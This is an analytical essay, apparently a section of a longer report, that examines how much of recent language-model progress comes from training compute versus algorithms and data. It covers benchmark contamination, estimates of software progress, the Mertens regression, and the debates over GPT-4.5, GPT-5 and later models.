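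This is good evidence that pre-training compute limited what open models could do on those four tasks, but the check is lenient. A flat line that ignores compute missed its target by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The formula also can't slope downwards, so an upward curve isn't a finding in itself. But on a separate measure of how well each predicted the upper boundary, the curve's error was about 21% lower than the flat line's.

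Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the maths boundary rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. But models of the same size can differ in training compute, and developers can now train a 13-billion-parameter model on far more text than they used to. When Zhang and colleagues plotted newer models against compute, the maths boundary had moved mainly at the high end.

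Further training also helps more on maths and instruction-following than on MMLU-Pro. Models fresh from pre-training are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on the other two. Their scores often fall when compute rises, while the boundary for models with further training rises much more consistently. Pre-training compute therefore seems to predict the performance developers can reach with further training better than it predicts a model's initial performance.

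The study can't show that compute caused the higher scores, because developers who can afford more of it may also have better data and more experienced staff. Among the leading models, including closed ones, scores on graduate-level science rose clearly with compute, but scores on two maths tests did not. Either the maths scores were already near the maximum, or something other than pre-training compute explained the differences between the models.

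The six benchmarks also measure fewer than six separate things. Three independent factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the first clearly rose with compute. More compute seems to have improved one broad ability, which supports the capability claim, but it had little effect on the differences between models captured by the other two factors.

### What benchmark scores leave out

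Benchmark scores are the main evidence for the capability claim, and they can rise without any gain in ability. Zhang and colleagues found that a billion-parameter model, named "Benchmaxx" by its creator, scored 83% on the hard reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. They didn't investigate why, but leaked questions or training aimed at the test would produce this pattern. Their method ignores a single outlier, but it can't remove contamination that many models share.

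They also looked for contamination in newer models by comparing scores on two maths tests. All 90 models came out after MATH-500, but only some came out after the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. If developers had trained on the AIME questions, the later models should have done better on that test than their MATH-500 scores predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). This check could have missed small amounts of contamination.

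Developers can also optimise for a benchmark without seeing its questions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a single ability for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks, then predict every score from the difference between the two. Anthropic's models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's tended to do the reverse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies are optimising for different things. A forecaster who looked only at the programming benchmark would mistake some of that specialisation for general progress.

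Saturation can make progress look slower than it is. Ho and colleagues say most benchmarks reach their ceiling within a few years or even months, after which a much better model can hardly score higher. Zhang's group examined an older set of tests and found that, by late in the period, extra compute brought little or no gain on any of them except MMLU. Someone using only those tests might have concluded that scaling had stopped working. Combining easy and hard benchmarks, as the ECI does, reduces this problem, but it relies on people to keep writing harder ones.

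Contamination and test-directed training could explain away the apparent capability gains only if they inflated scores more for models with more compute. This is possible, since larger models can memorise more, but it would be hard to explain the broad pattern across many benchmarks and model families this way. These problems should reduce a forecaster's confidence in the size of the gains much more than their confidence that the gains exist.

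Reliability in real work is a bigger gap in the evidence. A model that gets 95% of single steps right has little room to improve on a test of single steps. But raising that figure to 99.9% would raise its success rate on a ten-step job from 60% to 99%, which might determine whether anyone can leave it unsupervised. Real jobs can be harder than this calculation suggests because the steps are unclear, or easier because workers can notice and fix their mistakes. Ho and his co-authors found that their ability scores explain 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), so benchmark progress does carry over to longer tasks. But METR's tasks are also tests, and its main measure requires success only half the time.

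## How much of the progress came from compute, and how much from algorithms and data?

Models trained with more compute usually do better on tests, but they also tend to be newer, so their developers have had longer to improve their methods. A chart showing compute and scores rising together therefore can't establish the attribution claim that growth in compute explains most of the past improvement in the best models.

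### Effective compute

Researchers compare compute with other causes of progress by asking how much compute each improvement saves. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A developer with ten times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute. Because the factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, which gives compute log 10 / log 30, or 68%, and the methods the other 32%. The efficiency gain includes better data as well as better algorithms, so it is often called software progress.

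Software progress is hard to estimate because it has happened alongside the growth in compute. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on some test while training compute grows fivefold a year, or by 0.7 factors of ten. If each factor of ten in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) is worth 10 points, software must supply another 0.5 factors of ten, which is about 3× a year. If it is worth 15 points, software supplies only 0.1, or about 1.3× a year. If it is worth 6 points, software supplies 1.3, or about 20× a year. All three estimates fit the test scores equally well. To choose between them, researchers need small models trained with new methods or large models trained with old ones. Developers train plenty of the first kind, but few would pay to train a huge model with old methods.

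### Estimates from 3× to 20× a year

The best-known early estimate is from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models. They found that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold, so compute accounts for 62% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

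Ho reviewed this estimate and later ones in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, including estimates by Ho and colleagues in the paper behind the ECI, by Scher, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Scher's range is an 80% interval, while the others are based on 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed for the same capability, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
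| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |

One way to get such a number is to pick a capability level and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. This often leaves only a handful of models to compare, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements kept falling fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

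The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which requires stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 model assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and could bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best software, the model attributes some of the gains from software to compute and underestimates software progress. If laboratories with little compute have learned to use it more efficiently, the model overestimates software progress. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating, since the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate.

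His own best guess is now about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2× and 50×. The guess includes improvements in later training such as reinforcement learning, which the published estimates mostly miss. He says the number might change from day to day.

### A regression on 809 models

The strongest support for the attribution claim comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected training compute and MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

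ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ *C* + *period* + *developer* + ε

Here *y* is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and *C* is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. *Period* is an amount added for all models from the same period, *developer* is an amount added for all models from the same company, and ε is what the other terms don't explain.

With β estimated at 0.79, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scored 50% would rise to about 69%, and one that scored 90% would rise to about 95%. Dividing a bonus by β converts it into factors of ten in compute. Models from the last nine months of the data have a bonus of 0.69 over those from the first year, so the field became 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as efficient. Efficiency varied much more between developers. DeepSeek used compute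 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently.

Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across the 809 models. Developer and period explain about 21% between them, and the other 47% is specific to individual models. Yet Mertens and colleagues also credit compute with 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in their last.

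The 32% describes differences between models, and many of these models barely differ in compute. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard on which 770 models shared 211 base models. The data gives a fine-tuned copy the same compute as its original, so compute can't explain any difference between them. The higher percentages describe how much each term in the equation adds to one model's score. GPT-4.5 used far more compute than almost any other model, so the compute term dominates its score.

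Those percentages also depend on the baseline from which compute's contribution is measured. The published coefficients reproduce them if the baseline is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is tiny. A baseline of 10²² FLOP would lower them to about 52% and 81%.

The gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, 2.5 in log-odds, is more informative. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to progress across the field and 0.3 to OpenAI's advantage over Meta. The remaining −1.3 is specific to the two models. Compute's contribution exceeds the total gain because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for its compute, while Llama 2 70B did better.

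### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues assume it was about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the 8 × 10²³ FLOP used for Llama 2 70B. According to their data appendix, they took model sizes and amounts of training data for large proprietary models from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates. They acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain.

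Mertens and colleagues assume that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is probably about ten times too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the run achieved 30% to 40% of that, it used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only 1.4 × 10²⁷. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article in Transformer, puts the compute for a GPT-5 that continued OpenAI's old trend at about 10²⁷ FLOP, also well below the figure assumed for GPT-4.5.

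The table's last column uses a different value of β, 0.47, which Mertens and colleagues found when they looked only at the larger half of the models from major developers. At that value, ten times as much compute takes a model from 50% to only 61%.

| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Share of its score credited to compute | Share of the gain since Llama 2 70B, β = 0.79 | Share of the gain since Llama 2 70B, β = 0.47 |
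|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 88% | 115% | 68% |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 81% | 89% | 53% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 78% | 80% | 47% |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 73% | 65% | 39% |

The lower β may itself result from inflated figures, because overstating the compute of the largest models makes extra compute look less useful. The last column therefore probably understates compute's contribution. Still, attributing between half and four-fifths of the gain to compute seems easier to defend than attributing all of it.

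The starting model is also a problem. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the data for the year to September 2023, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if GPT-4.5 used 3 × 10²⁶, compute at the actual frontier grew about 15-fold, not 5,000-fold.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without LifeArchitect.AI's figures and still found that compute was the largest contributor. The best late model in that analysis is DeepSeek V3, listed at 10^25.8 (about 6 × 10²⁵) FLOP. This matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of the model's parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 37 billion of those parameters for each token, and its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With that correction and the same β, compute's share of the gain since Llama 2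 70B falls from about 80% to about 25%.

The analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models because its data don't include the compute a model uses while answering. When those models are added, progress at the frontier appears less dependent on training compute, though compute remains the largest factor in the analysis.

### Some innovations save more compute at larger scales

A regression can estimate how much efficiency improved without identifying which innovations improved it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to attribute the 22,000-fold gain to individual innovations. They trained small transformers, swapped individual components for older versions and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

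Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. Gundlach and his co-authors also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and that many language models used before transformers. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, much less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate gains. They then included estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, which brought the total to about 76, still 290 times too small.

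They found a possible explanation by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. After they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9, the remaining loss fell with training compute *C* as *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs and *C*^(−0.093) for transformers. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at one target loss and 29× at a lower one. A transformer with older versions of four components had an exponent of −0.089, so those components made little difference to how it scaled.

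Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers improves efficiency 352-fold. Balancing model size and data by Chinchilla's rule instead of the older rule from Kaplan and colleagues improves it another 3.7-fold. The other changes they included improve it a further 2.6-fold, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of that gain.

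The LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so this extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, and the two changes would still make up most of it. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and a similar effort might have found a better way to scale LSTMs. The estimate for Chinchilla's rule also uses the published constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had already corrected.

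If the general pattern is right, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. Suppose switching to a transformer improves efficiency 8-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 350-fold at 10²² FLOP. A developer who makes the switch and scales up from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP gains about 8.5 factors of ten in effective compute. The final model is the same whichever change we count first, but the transformer's share of the gain is 2.5 factors of ten (30%) if we count the scale-up first and only 0.9 (11%) if we count the switch first.

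It also means that measured software progress can continue after researchers stop inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to estimate that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute actually grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer. Forethought thinks the paper may understate the role of scale, because other studies suggest that mixture-of-experts designs save much more than half the compute, and that the saving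 grows with scale.

### How much of the algorithmic progress was better data?

At 10× a year, software progress would have made DeepSeek V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs aren't that different. He thinks much of the efficiency gain is due to data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on messy web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add synthetic data aimed at the tasks they want models to do.

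Patel and Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a filtered selection from much larger web crawls. Because losses are misleading to compare between models trained on different text, Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

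These two gains overlap. A model with both the 2025 design and the 2025 text improved on one with the 2019 design and text by 1.57× a year. That is about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold gain you would get by multiplying the separate gains.

The result may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can learn from almost anything. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Forethought cites another study in which filtering helped at small scales but hurt when there was enough compute. The choice of benchmarks also matters. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly contain multiple-choice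 questions in ordinary English.

Some progress that looks like the result of better data also comes from uncounted compute, such as the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

The same problem affects one of the most impressive results in Mertens and colleagues' paper, a 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left, and the compute figure seems to cover only the retraining. Training the original model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 took. Microsoft's 60-fold advantage may have a similar explanation, since Millidge's examples of successful synthetic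 data include its Phi models, and larger models generate much of that data.

### The best models since GPT-4

The attribution claim is about the best models, which aren't always the ones with the most training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55× a year. The table gives compute's share of the growth in effective compute at both rates.

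| Software progress per year | Compute's share if compute grows 5× a year | Compute's share if compute grows 1.55× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 39% |
| 3× | 59% | 29% |
| 10× | 41% | 16% |
| 50× | 29% | 10% |

These shares are rough, because the estimates of software progress come from different periods and depend on assumptions about compute. But for the best models between early 2023 and late 2025, growth in training compute accounts for less than half of the progress, even at the slowest rate of software progress Ho considers plausible. For 2012 to 2023, compute's share is 62% by his earlier estimate. The share would be higher if it also included the part of the transformer's advantage that appears only at scale.

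### Did compute pay for the ideas?

Someone who accepts these numbers could still argue that compute produced the software progress, because the shares above leave out experiments and other work, which together took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Researchers need large experiments partly because small ones can give misleading results. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

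Forethought adds that more compute can make good ideas easier to notice. When an innovation's advantage grows with scale, even a poor implementation will eventually outperform a carefully tuned alternative. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 1,000 times a well-built one would achieve, but that gain would still be hard to miss.

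The transformer is a poor example of an idea that needed a lot of compute, though. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs from 2017, and the transformer's advantage was already obvious. But they knew what to look for, while the transformer's inventors had to try many designs that failed. Chinchilla's rule fits Forethought's argument better because, by Forethought's account, it saved almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduced the compute needed about tenfold or more at the scale of today's largest models.

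Measuring how much of the software progress depended on compute would require comparing laboratories with similar staff but very different budgets for experiments, which none of these studies does. The studies support the attribution claim for training compute up to about 2023. Extending the claim to the best models of the next two and a half years also requires counting the experiments, whose contribution is still a guess.

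## Did larger pre-trained models stop paying off?

Training compute for the best models grew slowly after GPT-4, even though developers were buying more chips than ever. Perhaps they had tried larger pre-training runs and found them no longer worthwhile. Four events between November 2024 and November 2025 seemed to confirm that explanation: press reports of disappointing models at three companies, OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5, its release of GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Ilya Sutskever's claim that the age of scaling was ending.

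Each event has three possible explanations. Larger runs may have gained less than the scaling laws implied, which would be evidence against the loss claim or the capability claim. The gains may have followed the laws but been too small to justify their cost, which would count only against the continuation claim. Or developers may have had another use of compute that brought more improvement for a while. That would not count against any of the three claims, though growth in pre-training would then explain less of the progress in those years.

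| Explanation | What we should see | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | A finished model's loss is above the curve fitted to smaller models, or its loss is on the curve but its abilities lag. | The developer's forecast and the final loss |
| Poor value | Loss and test scores are on trend, but the model earns too little to justify its cost. | Each model's training cost, running cost and revenue |
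| Better alternative | Developers stop enlarging pre-training runs, then start again once the alternative gets expensive. | The pre-training compute of later models |

Developers keep most of the evidence in the last column secret, so outsiders have to work with test scores and rough estimates of compute.

### The Orion reports and GPT-4.5 concern the same model

In late 2024, unnamed employees told several publications that their companies' next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the reports. OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI also found that synthetic data made Orion too similar to the company's older models. Google's next Gemini was improving more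 slowly than expected despite more data and compute. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, which reportedly wasn't good enough for its size and cost.

It was unfair to compare Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, took only about 15 times as much as GPT-4 if its training run used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, that increase was about two-thirds as large, so the scaling laws implied a smaller improvement.

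The detail about the first quarter of training looks worse for the compute-driven view, because a quarter of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly four times GPT-4's compute, so Orion should already have been ahead. However, a model partway through training usually has a higher loss than a finished model with the same compute, because its learning rate hasn't come down yet. And if the whole run took only 10²⁶ FLOP, the lowest plausible figure, a quarter of it is only slightly more than GPT-4 used.

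Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the reports with "There is no wall." Dario Amodei saw no sign of levelling off either, though he said progress could stop at any time. Both men had companies to finance and would probably have said the same if the reports were true, so their denials are weak evidence against the reports.

Epoch AI's ECI scores partly support the employees. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 135.6 in February 2025, no better than the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 135.8. The new Opus model that Anthropic released that May scored only 0.7 points above the smaller Sonnet model released with it. These gaps are well within the margin of error, but they suggest that size alone added little capability at the time.

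GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 11.4 points above the original GPT-4. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of what to expect, because they differ mainly in size. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about nine times as much compute and added 10 points. Going from 70 to 405 billion took about six times as much and added 3.5 points. Those gains equal roughly 11 and 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At those rates, a 15-fold increase should add between 5 and 13 points. If methods also became three times as efficient each year for two years, the expected gain rises to between 10 and 23 points.

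The actual gain is near the bottom of that range, so it fits either the old returns or a mild shortfall. Using the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the baseline, which scored four points lower than the original, would raise GPT-4.5's gain to nearly 16 points. The loss would be a better test. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that 15 times GPT-4's compute should lower total loss by less than 2%, and OpenAI could check its own prediction to that precision.

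The case that GPT-4.5 was poor value is much stronger. DeepSeek V3, released two months before GPT-4.5, used around a hundredth of the compute and scored only 4.5 points lower. Seven weeks after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which had almost the same score and a far lower price. GPT-4.5 may also have been worse at coding, one of the most profitable uses of AI, than a smaller Anthropic model from the previous October. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought so.

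A better model was also already available when GPT-4.5 launched. OpenAI had built o1, its first full reasoning model, on GPT-4o, using extra training and longer thinking to raise the score from about 129 to 142.7. This was a bigger gain than GPT-4.5 got from 15 times GPT-4's compute and two years of better methods. GPT-4.5 was 2 points above Epoch AI's trend line for models without such reasoning but 6 points below the line for models with it. The launch therefore disappointed people partly because they were now comparing GPT-4.5 with reasoning models.

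### Why OpenAI spent less on training GPT-5

OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI argues that new post-training techniques explain why. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and any other training that follows pre-training. The new techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

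In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. A sensible developer would choose to triple post-training even if the scaling laws for pre-training held perfectly. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training techniques let developers match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, though it calls this figure rough.

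This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI says that post-training needs many experiments and specially made data, and that experiments and training are both slower on a large model. Rivals were overtaking OpenAI, and people had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. By this account, OpenAI did as much post-training on a smaller model as it had time for.

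OpenAI also lacked the chips for a much larger run. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. After OpenAI set aside chips to serve its users, such a run would have left few for experiments. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic.

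Some developers did use more compute, and their results are the best evidence against this account. Grok 4 used five times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scored 3 points lower on the ECI. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth also used much more compute than most leading models without clearly beating them. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result with Grok 4 and lacked its rivals' algorithms. If so, these results show that compute can't make up for weaker methods, which is a problem for the attribution claim. They don't show what the same methods would have achieved with less compute, so they provide little evidence about a shortfall.

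Developers may have favored post-training over larger pre-training runs because it gave better returns. This explanation can be tested because that advantage has to run out. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would close a 100-fold gap with pre-training in eight months if pre-training stayed the same size. After that, tripling post-training would take as much compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. If larger pre-trained models had instead fallen seriously short of expected gains, developers would have had little reason to return to larger pre-training runs, even with plenty of chips.

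### Sutskever's age of research and Google's reply

When Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a new age of research was beginning, he was repeating nearly the same thing he had said a year earlier. In response to the Orion reports, he had said that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". He changed only the dates of the age of scaling, which he first placed in the 2010s and later between 2020 and 2025. Many people took the 2025 statement as a verdict on scaling from someone who had done as much as anyone to start it, but a forecaster who had already taken the first statement into account had little reason to change their forecast after the second.

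He also offered no new measurements. He had left OpenAI in 2024, and his remark that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training was based on what people said on Twitter. He runs a company that pitches investors on research instead of scale, so he has an interest in the claim too. Since he agreed that a hundredfold increase in scale would still make a difference, his position fits the claim that larger models were poor value better than the claim that their gains fell short.

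One week earlier, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pre-training and post-training. He described the jump from Gemini 2.5 as one of the biggest the team had seen and said there were no walls in sight. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.4 points above the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same as that model's 9-point gain over Gemini 2.0 Pro. This put Google a point below the trend for the whole field.

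Vinyals's statement is some evidence against a shortfall because Google employees had complained of one a year before. But Google could have improved pre-training as much through better data or a better architecture as by enlarging it, and an executive promoting a new model would want to call the jump historic whether or not it was.

### How large was the jump to Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, examines the size of the improvement. Anthropic had fitted its models' scores with a line that changes slope at a chosen model. If the slope changes at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, which is 4.28 times as fast. Two months of progress at the new rate then equal about eight and a half at the old one. If the slope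 changes one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, it less than doubles, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

The post's own reading of Anthropic's chart gives a smaller jump. Opus 4.6 appears to score about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain that would take six months at the old rate. The writer notices the mismatch and wonders whether the chart was misread. With so few models after the change in slope, a small difference in one score or release date changes the estimate a lot.

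The post's most dramatic number, a time horizon, depends heavily on whether the jump equals eight and a half months of ordinary progress or six. The writer assumes that the time horizon doubles with every three months of ordinary progress. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, eight and a half months gives 87 hours, but six months gives only 48.

The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, an independent reference page, Anthropic adapted the public method but uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these benchmarks to the public data, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its internal tests more than to public ones. The technology writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the Mythos Preview score to the public scale and got a less impressive jump, but at least one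 older model in his chart has the wrong score, according to the post.

The cause may have been a larger pre-training run. Anthropic credits human research and won't give details. It interviewed the people involved to rule out that earlier AI models had done much of the work. Leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had used around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the company's total supply of compute rather than any information about the run. If he is right, a run of this size came a year before You's expected date.

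The writer found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Even if Greenblatt's figure is correct, we would still need to know how much compute Opus 4.6 took to judge the return on compute. If Mythos Preview took ten times as much, its 8-point gain would be ordinary by the standard of the Llama models. If it took three times as much, the return would be about 17 points for each factor of ten, and most of the gain would probably have come from something other than compute.

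The post also notes that 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly on the long-term trend for the largest training runs. A run on that compute trend could produce an above-trend jump in capabilities only if Anthropic's earlier models had fallen behind the compute trend. In that case the jump was a one-off catch-up, and the writer thinks it was probably an outlier. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on Epoch AI's public index in June with a score of 162.5, only half a point above trend.

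### GPT-6 Astra arrived on the trend line

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives its ECI score as 166, while another Epoch AI page gives 167. GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier, a rise of 15 or 16 points a year. A trend line based on data Epoch AI collected two days before the launch implied a score of 165.3 for the launch date, with a 90% range from 162 to 171.

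The index didn't stall after the Orion reports. According to Epoch AI, the leading models' rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. This rules out a stall in AI progress as a whole, but if pre-training had stopped working, a better alternative could still have kept the index rising.

OpenAI probably did return to a larger training run with GPT-6 Astra. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the company's statement that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Epoch AI's highest estimate for GPT-4.5 was 100,000 chips of an older type. If each new chip does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run achieved 35% of that, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 130 days. But a compute estimate also requires the run's duration, and some of that time may have gone to reinforcement learning.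 Astra also costs 2.5 times as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI may have set the higher price because the model is larger or because it wanted to earn more.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so even the developer doesn't attribute the gain to scale alone. Lee reports that the model scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Extra pre-training should improve most abilities together, so these uneven scores suggest that targeted training contributed to the gain.

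If pre-training runs grew again in 2026, it's odd that the index kept rising at the same rate. The larger runs may have made up for fading gains from post-training, or they may have added very little. Both explanations fit the straight line, but they have opposite implications for scaling.

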